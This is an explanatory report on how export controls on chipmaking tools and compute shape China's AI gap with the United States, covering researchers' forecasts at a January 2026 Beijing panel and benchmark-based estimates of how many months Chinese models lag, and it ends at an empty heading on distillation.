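# China's AI research gap with the United States and the constraint of advanced chipmaking tools

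## What links AI research to chipmaking tools?

At a conference in Beijing on 10 January 2026, several of China's leading AI researchers said that more risk-taking and innovation could narrow the country's technological gap with the United States. They also said that a lack of advanced chipmaking tools was holding China back, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral.

Chipmaking tools limit how many advanced chips a country can make and how good those chips are. Those chips, together with any it imports, determine its compute, the computing power available to train, test and run AI models. Compute limits how many experiments a laboratory can run and how large a model it can train. Laboratories use these experiments to find out what makes a model better. Each of these dependencies is only partial, and much of the argument about China's prospects is over how strong they are.

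### Terms and companies

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them. In pretraining, the model picks up its basic abilities by learning to predict huge amounts of text. Post-training then refines how it handles particular tasks. Inference means running the finished model for users. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, and an open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run.

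Training and inference both run on AI accelerators, chips specialised for AI calculations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, describes two core components. The logic die, a single piece of silicon, does the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips beside it, supplies the data, and the arithmetic units sit idle when data arrive late. Most companies that design accelerators leave the manufacturing to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. The foundry builds circuits on a silicon disc called a wafer. In a step called lithography, it projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light. The most advanced lithography machines use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light.

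Export controls are rules that forbid selling certain goods or services abroad, or require a licence to do so. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022 on national security grounds, partly to keep them from the Chinese military, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI*. Separate controls cover the machines that make such chips.

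Five Chinese developers of models, three Chinese hardware companies and three foreign ones come up again and again:

- Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models and designs some of its own chips.
- Tencent, the conglomerate that owns WeChat, makes the Hunyuan models.
- Zhipu, which also goes by the name Z.ai, grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019 and makes the GLM models.
- Moonshot makes the Kimi models.
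- DeepSeek makes open-weight models under its own name.
- Huawei designs the Ascend accelerators and is China's leading designer of AI chips.
- SMIC is the state-backed foundry on which Huawei relies.
- CXMT is China's largest memory maker and has begun to produce HBM.
- ASML, a Dutch company, is the only seller of EUV lithography machines.
- TSMC, in Taiwan, is the foundry that makes Nvidia's most advanced chips.
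- Nvidia, an American company, designs the accelerators that Chinese laboratories have until recently preferred for training, as AFP reported in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

### From tools to chips

SMIC cannot buy EUV machines, so it prints fine circuits in several passes with an older kind of lithography. The extra passes slow the factory down and raise its costs, and the circuits are still coarser than those made with EUV. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors (the tiny switches that do the calculating) on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin accelerators fits about 224 million.

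A designer can make up for this with larger dies, but these lower the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Defects fall more or less evenly across a wafer, so the chance that a die has none shrinks exponentially with its area. If a die has a 50 per cent chance of being free of defects, one twice as large has a 25 per cent chance. This seems to be why Huawei has moved to smaller dies. Its 2025 accelerator, the Ascend 910C, had two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many of which reportedly came from TSMC. The Ascend 950, which depends much more on SMIC, has two of about 400 square millimetres each.

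Memory is the tighter limit for now. Epoch AI considers HBM the main constraint on Huawei's output in 2026, and only a fifth of the HBM that CXMT makes is usable, according to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of CXMT's trouble comes from missing tools and how much from inexperience with a difficult product. The cause is clearer for SMIC. Mint attributes much of its limited capacity and slow expansion to difficulty getting high-end equipment. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tight controls, goes further, arguing that the equipment controls are why Chinese companies cannot make AI chips at scale.

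### From chips to compute

Total compute is the number of chips multiplied by the computing power of each, and Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, trails Nvidia on both. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, roughly a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. On paper, each Huawei chip also delivers about a seventh as much computation as an Nvidia chip. Huawei's output would therefore equal about 880,000 H100s, an Nvidia accelerator that first shipped in 2022, which is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. The real gap is probably larger, since Huawei's software is less mature and gets less out of the hardware.

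Chinese laboratories have had more computing power than China's own chipmaking would allow, because they can also use chips made elsewhere. They can buy what export rules allow, stockpile chips before the rules tighten, smuggle them in, or rent accelerators in data centres abroad, known as remote access. Mint cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that remote access accounts for nearly a quarter of China's compute and smuggled chips for a further fifth. Even "Chinese" accelerators rely heavily on foreign factories. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes how Huawei obtained about 3 million dies from TSMC through a proxy company, in breach of the controls.

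These detours explain why the shortage of tools did not hold China back more in the past, and several are now closing. Epoch AI expects Huawei's stock of foreign HBM to run out in 2026. On 19 November 2026 an American rule took effect that covers certain overseas data centres renting large amounts of advanced compute to companies headquartered in China; operators already doing so must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). With fewer detours, more of China's compute has to come from its own factories, so the tools in those factories matter more. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* similarly argues that China's ability to build compute on a competitive scale will ultimately depend on a self-sufficient chip supply chain.

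### From compute to better models

Laboratories spend compute on experiments, training and inference, and a shortage in any of these can become the bottleneck, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). The final training run, which produces the released model, takes a smaller share of research and development compute spending than people tend to assume. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese laboratories that disclosed this spending in their stock-market filings. Final runs took an estimated 9.6 per cent of the money at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at Zhipu and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. The rest went on testing ideas at various scales, generating artificial training data and training models that were never released.

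Excluding final training runs, OpenAI had about $4.5 billion for research computing in 2024, while Zhipu had about $190 million over the twelve months to June 2025. The estimates are rough, and Zhipu's excludes hardware it owns, but OpenAI's figure is more than twenty times as large and would still be larger if the estimates were off by a good deal. OpenAI's budget has since grown. It committed about $50 billion to compute for all purposes in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

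ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, a translated transcript of the Beijing conference, gives a small example of how scarcity affects research. Lin Junyang, speaking as technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen, recalled that his team had tested ideas on a model with 1.8 billion parameters because it lacked the resources to run every experiment on one with 7 billion.

Results from small tests may often fail to carry over to large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a better one, so its advantage grew with scale. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023, the paper attributed 88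 per cent of the efficiency gains it could reconstruct (measured on a logarithmic scale) to two changes whose benefits grow with scale, the transformer itself and a better rule for balancing model size against training data. A laboratory that can run only small tests would be liable to underrate such changes. The extrapolation is the weak point, because the largest model in the paper's own experiments had 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

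Compute also limits the size of the model. Pretraining computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) times the number of tokens it is trained on. DeepSeek's V4 came in two sizes. The larger uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, while the smaller uses 13 billion and was trained on 32 trillion, so the larger took nearly four times as much computation to pretrain. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company reports that the larger model has more knowledge and does better on the most complex tasks, but that the smaller one gets comparable results on reasoning when given more time to work through a problem. Better methods can let a smaller model match a larger one, though finding them takes experiments, which also use compute. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company reports that by September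 2026 it had a new small model whose base version performed about as well as the larger V4 with far fewer parameters per token.

How far China's many strong researchers can make up for its missing compute depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates this elasticity for four leading AI firms between 2014 and 2024, and the result depends on the model used. In the baseline version, research labour substitutes easily for compute. In a version that allows for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity drops to about zero, which means that extra researchers add almost nothing without extra compute. Data from four firms cannot settle which version is closer to the truth.

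There is some recent but thin evidence from Chinese laboratories. Zhipu's GLM-5.5, due in November 2026, was running late, and one of Reuters' sources thought the new limits on overseas compute could push it into 2027. VOA cites a person familiar with Moonshot who said that losing all overseas compute could stretch the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. Both forecasts are anonymous, and the limits had been in force for only a week when Reuters reported the delay to GLM-5.5, so they can hardly have caused all of the delay.

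### Three different gaps

The "gap" between Chinese and American AI can mean a difference in the quality of released models, the originality of research or the amount of compute. These gaps differ greatly in size, and people often cite evidence about one when arguing about another.

Analysts usually measure the model gap in months. DeepSeek judged that V4 trailed the best models by about three to six months in reasoning, and Mint puts Chinese developers overall around six months behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the gap could reach nine months. These figures all compare models that outsiders can test.

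The research gap concerns who invents the next paradigm, a basic approach that others then refine, as large-scale pretraining was. No index measures this gap. EyeShenzhen (2026) reported that Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, still thought OpenAI was the most likely source of the next paradigm. A laboratory that copies quickly can have a small model gap but a large research gap. The line between inventing and refining is blurry, though. DeepSeek's redesign of how V4 handles very long texts left the basic approach in place, but it was original work by any ordinary standard and cut the computation per token to 27 per cent of what V4's predecessor needed.

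The compute gap is by far the widest, though its size depends on what is counted. Since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which excludes smuggled chips, puts Chinese companies' share of the world's stock at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. Neither figure for China includes the accelerators its laboratories rent from foreign owners abroad.

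A country with a tenth of the compute can be only months behind if it concentrates that compute and learns from the leader. RAND compares compute to production lines. A manufacturer with few lines can still make one excellent product if it uses them all for it, but it cannot also make many products, sell them everywhere and try out new ones. Followers also spend less on exploration. Denain and Wu point out that if most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer from the leader can reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost. One way to learn it is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

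Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* goes further, concluding that denying China compute does not preserve an American lead in models at all. By its figures, the model gap shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its chip controls. This counts against the simple view that less compute immediately means worse models. But Chinese laboratories could still rent Nvidia's best chips abroad during that period, so the narrowing is poor evidence of how they will do without those chips.

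## What do China's leading AI researchers say about the gap?

China's leading AI researchers mostly accept that their laboratories are behind. They disagree on whether a Chinese company could take the lead. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, sounded much more confident in June 2026 than in January.

### The AGI-Next panel

The Beijing conference on 10 January was called AGI-Next, after artificial general intelligence, a common name for AI that could do most intellectual work. Zhipu hosted it with Tsinghua University, where Tang is also a professor, and Tang brought the speakers together. The panelists were Tang, Lin Junyang of Alibaba, Yao Shunyu of Tencent (not the AI researcher of the same name who worked at Anthropic) and Yang Qiang, a computer scientist at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Yang Zhilin, the head of Moonshot, gave a technical talk but did not join the panel. DeepSeek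 sent nobody because it was busy with a new model, according to ChinaTalk.

The moderator, Li Guangmi, ended by asking how likely it was that the world's most advanced AI company would be Chinese in three to five years, and what China would need to move from following to leading. Nobody defined "most advanced", and the four answers seem to be based on different definitions.

Yao thought the probability was quite high, though he gave no number. He argued that once someone has shown that something works, Chinese teams copy it quickly and often improve on it, as they did with electric vehicles. But he thought that if compute turned out to be the bottleneck, China would need a breakthrough in lithography and a stronger software ecosystem, though it already had the electricity and infrastructure. Chinese developers would also need business customers, at home or abroad, who pay well for AI. Above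 all, China needed more people willing to take very risky bets on new paradigms.

Yao had explained the point about customers earlier in the discussion, according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026), a second translation of the panel. In his example, a well-paid engineer has ten tasks a day, of which the best model gets nine right and a weaker one gets five. Fixing the mistakes takes time and money, so businesses will pay a premium for the best model, whereas most consumers hardly notice the difference. If Yao is right, a laboratory that lags by a few months loses little revenue from consumers but a lot from businesses, whose money helps pay for the next round of compute.

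Yao was optimistic about China catching up, which is compatible with his view that the next paradigm would most likely come from OpenAI. A Chinese company could lead in 2030 by perfecting an approach that OpenAI had introduced in 2027, but it would have to adopt it very quickly.

Lin called it a dangerous question. When Li pressed him for a number, he said 20 per cent, but called even that very optimistic. His main reason was compute. He said the United States had ten to a hundred times as much, and that existing commitments already used up most of what Chinese laboratories had. Epoch AI's national totals suggest a ratio closer to seven, but the difference between individual laboratories, such as OpenAI and Zhipu, can be much larger.

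Lin thought scarcity might help, because laboratories with few chips have to tune their algorithms and infrastructure closely, while rich ones have little reason to. He suggested that China might go further and design models and chips together. He regretted missing an earlier chance to do so. In 2021 Alibaba's chip team asked him what models would look like in three years, because a new chip took about that long to bring out, and he would not commit to an answer. Five years later the basic design was still the transformer, so the chip team could have planned around it.

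Liu quotes Lin as saying "Below 20 percent" in *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, whereas both translations of the panel give the figure as 20 per cent. The difference matters little, since Lin calls 20 per cent optimistic in every version. The Reuters report that TechCentral carried could mislead more, because it quotes Lin describing Chinese laboratories as "relatively strapped for cash". ChinaTalk has "relatively constrained", which fits better because the rest of the sentence is about compute.

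Yang Qiang compared AI to the internet, which began in the United States. China caught up quickly, he said, and produced world-leading applications such as WeChat. He expected something similar with AI, sooner in consumer products than in business software, where Chinese customers are reluctant to pay. For business, he recommended learning from Palantir, an American company whose engineers adapt general tools to each client's work. He gave no probability, but his optimism does not really conflict with Lin's estimate of 20 per cent, because China could do everything he predicted with second-best models.

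In his own talk, Tang had already said that some people thought China's open-weight models had overtaken the American ones, but that the gap "might still be widening" because most American models are closed. (Geopolitechs reports the milder claim that the gap may not have narrowed.) Tang may have meant that outsiders cannot see the methods behind closed models or test stronger models that a company keeps to itself. Anyone with access to a released closed model can still test how good it is.

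On the panel, Tang acknowledged a gap in research, particularly in company laboratories. He put his hopes in younger researchers who take risks and in a better business environment, which he asked the government to help create. He also argued that each further increase in scale now brings less improvement for the money, so laboratories will have to compete on how much intelligence they gain per unit of investment. He expected this pressure to produce a new paradigm during 2026. Such competition would suit laboratories that are short of compute, but only if returns to scale are also falling for the American laboratories, and Tang could not see their internal results.

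News outlets drew nearly opposite conclusions from the event. TechCentral reported in its headline that China was closing in on the US lead, while Semafor reported in *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) that the speakers saw only a slim chance of catching up. Semafor's summary fits Lin's remarks but not Yao's.

### Assessments later in 2026

Some months after the summit, DeepSeek estimated in *DeepSeek-V4* that it was three to six months behind, but only on standard reasoning benchmarks. On those tests, V4 beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro but fell slightly short of the newer GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the estimate seems to reflect how long ago American companies had released models of similar strength. V4 also trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro on tests of knowledge and the leading closed models on agent tasks, in which a model carries out many steps with software tools. DeepSeek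 gave no lag in months for either. V4 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests with very long texts.

Tang's tone had changed by June. On 17 June Zhipu released GLM-5.2. Shen (2026) reported in *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026* that it ranked second in the world for front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see), behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The next day a user on X asked when a Chinese model would reach Fable's level. The US government had just demanded a halt to foreign access to Fable 5 on national security grounds, according to 凤凰网's *中国大模型何时能达Fable级别？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the exchange.

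An independent researcher who posts as Teortaxes suggested November or December. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes competing models, thought it would probably be the first quarter of 2027. He added that catching up on benchmarks was relatively easy, but that it would be impressive if China matched "true usefulness" by then. Tang replied that it "won't take that long", without saying whether he meant benchmarks or usefulness. In the same account, Zhang Youyu, a researcher at Peking University, thought GLM-5.2 could replace the leading foreign models in most everyday programming, but was still behind the very best in deep mathematical reasoning and in combining knowledge from different fields.

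In July, Chinese practitioners spoke more concretely about hardware at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) relays their comments, mostly without names. They put Huawei's accelerators about two generations behind the leading international chips, and one called them "less than H100". Training a frontier model therefore still relied largely on chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, which Chinese laboratories accessed through partners abroad. By then the laboratories treated the shortage as something to manage rather than as a crisis, though it left them with less compute and they had to spend engineering time adapting their models to Chinese chips. Text models also earned little in China, much as Yao had complained in January, and a growing share of the laboratories' revenue came from abroad.

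Chinese contacts at the conference thought in July 2026 that usable domestic EUV machines were about five years away. That would be around mid-2031, just after the window in Li's question closes. If they are right, Yao's forecast would have to come true without the lithography breakthrough he had listed first. The same contacts thought Washington was more likely to grant access to TSMC's factories than to EUV machines.

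Since the American rule on overseas computing took effect in November, the frankest accounts from inside China's AI labs have been anonymous. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, cites a person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations who said that computing capacity in China could not make up for a complete loss of overseas compute, and that Moonshot's next flagship model, Kimi K4, could slip to around the middle of 2027. A source speaking about Zhipu blamed the delay of GLM-5.5 partly on American safeguards against distillation.

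Tencent admitted in an official document for Hy4, its November model, that a gap remains in research-level mathematics and long coding tasks, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the industry, told VOA that the new rule would hurt Moonshot and Alibaba more than developers who already train partly on Chinese hardware. He called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

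### Has Tang's prediction come true?

Taken together with Musk's forecast, Tang's reply implied that Chinese laboratories would match Fable 5 by about the end of 2026. As of early December, that has not happened, although Zhipu came close on one measure.

Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August. It scored 60 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests, according to the company's *GLM-5.3 (max)*. On 1 September the company put Fable 5 at 62 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Hindustan Times' *The Brains Who Powered China's Surprising AI Leap* reported Zhipu's claim that GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos 5, a more restricted relative of Fable, in cybersecurity. Someone judging Tang's prediction that month could reasonably have called it nearly right.

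The near-tie disappeared when the index changed. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a version that gives 60 per cent of its weight to tests with private questions or answers, which developers cannot easily prepare for. GLM-5.3 scored 32, which was 26 points below the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, and also below Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. The new version also gives more weight to practical, many-step tasks, so preparation for public tests may not explain the whole drop. Either way, Musk's distinction between benchmarks and usefulness looks stronger than it did in August.

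Users see a much smaller difference. On Arena, a site where people vote between answers from anonymous models, Fable 5 scored 1504 in the week of 16 to 22 November and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, scored 1488, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 16-point lead means voters would prefer Fable 5 about 52% of the time. Even so, Fable 5 ranked sixth and Kimi K3 twenty-second. In front-end coding, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max ranked ninth. The top ten in that category included Fable 5.2 but not the original Fable 5, so a Chinese model may already have passed Tang's mark in that skill.

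Zhipu's latest model, GLM-5.4, does not settle whether Tang's claim is right. The company released it on 23 November without benchmark results, according to Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*. Zhipu said the model performs like others with two to three trillion parameters, but admitted that it tends to reason for too long and get confused. The much larger GLM-5.5 would have been a better test, but its delay leaves very little time for Tang's claim to come true. Anthropic has meanwhile moved on to Fable 5.2, so a Chinese model that matched Fable 5 in December would still be behind the frontier.

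### The speakers' motives

Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong in the same week as the January summit, raising HK$4.35 billion. With new shareholders, Tang had good reason to promote the company he founded, so his warning that the gap might be widening deserves more weight than his reply to Musk, which came within days of a product launch. But the need for money can also give laboratories a reason to stress their lack of resources. Liu describes Chinese start-ups as burning through cash with fewer investors to turn to than American ones, and Li closed the panel by calling for more capital and compute.

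Semafor mentions an analyst who suspected the speakers of lobbying Beijing to allow purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips. The timing is consistent with this, since Donald Trump had approved exports of the H200 but Beijing had not yet agreed to let it in. According to Liu, Reuters later reported that Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and ByteDance had received conditional approval to buy some. The speakers' answers are weaker evidence of lobbying. None of the four mentioned the H200 in answering Li's last question, and Yao's emphasis on lithography supports making chips in China at least as much as importing them. Lin's complaint about compute would help the case for imports, but independent estimates also show a very large gap, so he was not necessarily exaggerating.

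Politeness probably made the forecasts more optimistic. Lin remarked that nobody is supposed to be discouraging on such an occasion. He was also the guest of a competitor, Tang, who later praised both him and Yao for their daring. Lin's figure of 20 per cent was awkward to give in that company, which is a reason to think he meant it. Yao's optimism was easier to express, especially in his first public appearance for Tencent, though he spent most of his answer on the obstacles.

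The anonymous speakers also had interests. At WAIC, the most common request to Washington was to remove Chinese companies from its sanctions and export-control lists, and several practitioners argued that laboratories short of compute would cut corners on safety. People close to Moonshot might overstate the harm from the November rule, hoping Washington will relax it, or understate it to reassure investors. DeepSeek's admission is the easiest to trust because the company published it alongside the supporting scores, which anyone can check by downloading the model.

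## How large is the gap when it is measured?

Most measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese models roughly three to nine months behind the best American ones. The range is wide mainly because evaluators choose different tests. Chinese models look closest on public benchmarks and everyday coding, and furthest behind on private tests and difficult scientific work.

### How to calculate a lag

A Chinese model's lag on an index is the time between its release and that of the first American model that scored at least as high.

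Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released on 6 November 2025, scores 145.05 on it. OpenAI had passed that level on 16 April 2025 with o3, which scores 146.76. By this measure, Kimi K2 Thinking was 204 days, or nearly seven months, behind.

That number is imprecise, because Epoch AI's error range for Kimi's score runs from 142.80 to 146.99. At the top of the range, Kimi would have beaten o3, and its closest American match would be a later model such as xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025. The lag would then be about four months.

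Epoch AI also calculates a lag for China as a whole. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model available and counts back to the last time the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months. It was never shorter than four months, and it peaked at 14 in May 2024, just as a Chinese model passed GPT-4. The lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, so it varies a lot with release schedules.

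Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the same index. This is a reasonable but imperfect proxy for the national gap, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

### Measurements in 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the larger version of V4. CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was on a par with GPT-5 and about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months.

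CAISI uses item response theory, a method from the statistics of school exams. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so a model has an even chance on a task that matches its ability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. The 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds of solving a given task, so it would have a 93 per cent chance on a task that V4 Pro has a 50 per cent chance of solving.

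In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that Zhipu's June model was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. The July results include no test of abstract reasoning, on which V4 Pro had solved 46 per cent of the tasks and GPT-5.5 79 per cent, so they do not show that China had gained two months since V4.

GLM-5.2 is a good example of how much the choice of test matters, because several other evaluators tested it. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* matched it with GPT-5.4 on the Artificial Analysis index as it stood in June. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested only cybersecurity, using short tasks and longer simulated attacks on computer networks.

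| Tests | American model at GLM-5.2's level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Cybersecurity (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| Short cybersecurity tasks (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| All domains (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| Simulated network attacks (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 7 months |

A widely read figure for Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, needs correcting. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, in Tom's Hardware, cites Epoch AI for a six-to-seven-month gap "in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. The figure almost certainly comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which covers only cybersecurity. Barry found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, but that result is little evidence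 of the model's general ability.

Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) gives the most optimistic reading of the gap, concluding that it has "effectively closed", with the top American model leading by 2.7 per cent in March. According to a summary by Fudan University, that figure compares ratings on the voting site Arena for Claude Opus 4.6 and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, a model from TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

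A percentage difference between Arena ratings means very little, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would make the percentage much smaller without changing any predicted vote. With top ratings near 1,500, a 2.7 per cent lead is about 40 points, so voters would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. That lead is small, but the votes measure which answers people like, and people often cannot tell which of two plausible answers is correct.

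Other percentages have the same weakness or a worse one. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). On 9 October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, reported a gap of about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Less than three weeks later, a change to the Artificial Analysis index quadrupled the gap it showed.

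### A change of index in autumn 2026

In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware. When Artificial Analysis launched this version of the index in October, the leader had 58 points and Kimi had 46. The gap grew from 12 points to 18 in about a month, mainly because Anthropic had released a stronger model.

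Scores from before the autumn are not comparable with these. The Next Web (2026) reported in early July that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on version 4.1 of the index. The same model scored 39 on version 4.3, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GLM-5.2*. American models' scores fell too. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 in August, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and 51 on version 4.3. The drop from GLM-5.2's 51 to Kimi K3.1 Pro's 47 therefore doesn't show that Chinese models got worse. Kimi scored 14 points higher than GLM-5.2's successor on the same version of the index.

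The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model changed most with the move from version 4.3 to version 5, which widened it from 3 points to 12.

Converting the current 18-point gap into months requires knowing when American models first reached 47 on version 5. For comparisons over time, Artificial Analysis has launched a separate Progress Index, which IT之家 reports places models released since November 2022 on one continuous scale.

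### Why the measurements disagree

Lags are longer when developers cannot see the questions in advance. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models trailed by eight to ten months on eight private benchmarks, but by four to six months on nine public ones. CAISI saw the same pattern in V4 Pro, which looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report and eight months behind on the ones CAISI used. CAISI had fixed its list beforehand, so it could not have picked benchmarks to make V4 look bad.

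Tuning models to public tests probably explains part of this. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, many laboratories buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. The practice is common across the industry, so American companies do it too, but Interconnects thinks Zhipu has particular reason to, because good scores affect its share price and help it raise money.

Developers also choose which results to publish. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and Fable 5 on 12. Even an honest selection can hide a gap if the tests are too easy. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored at least 96 per cent on CAISI's three tests of school competition mathematics. But on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 Pro scored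 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent.

In everyday work the difference can disappear. Bloomberg Businessweek and Vals AI, an evaluation company, asked seven American and Chinese models to build an online coffee shop from the same instructions. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that most of the sites worked perfectly. Building the site cost $48.99 with Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max, though it cost only $4.35 with OpenAI's cheap model, GPT 5.6 Luna. A single task that most models complete can't show which is best, but it does show why a business might not pay for the best one. The start-up Polsia cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a MiniMax model, though its founder said he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem.

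The gap reappears on harder tests, but not on all of them. On HLE-Diamond, a set of very difficult questions that test knowledge and reasoning equally, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 per cent and Kimi K3.1 Pro 37 per cent, according to IT之家. On a test of scientific research tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent and Kimi 34 per cent. But Kimi came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, with 67 per cent. On another coding test, which measures whether the maintainers of a real project would accept a model's changes, DeepSeek's small V4.1 Flash scored 28 per cent, slightly more than Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

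Factual accuracy is another weak point for Chinese models. The new index gives 15 per cent of its weight to a test that rewards correct answers and penalises invented ones, and Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese models fell further behind on that test. A model can write working code and still be unreliable about facts, so adding or dropping such a test changes the measured lag.

In cybersecurity, a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in which Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and the best American models to step 28.5. In a test of 41 software flaws, the best American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Even so, UK AISI found that open-weight models had been catching up, with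 a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 compared with six to ten for models from the first nine months of 2025. American models are improving so fast at hacking that half a year makes a great difference. The testers switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so the scores reflect what the models could do rather than what an ordinary customer would get.

All these comparisons leave out models that companies have finished but not released. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Anthropic and OpenAI often withhold their best models for months, whereas Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. It therefore adds two months to Epoch AI's average gap of seven months. The adjustment is a personal estimate, but raising the figure seems right. The delay matters most for research, because a laboratory can use an unreleased model to help build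 the next one.

### Distillation and the dispute over it

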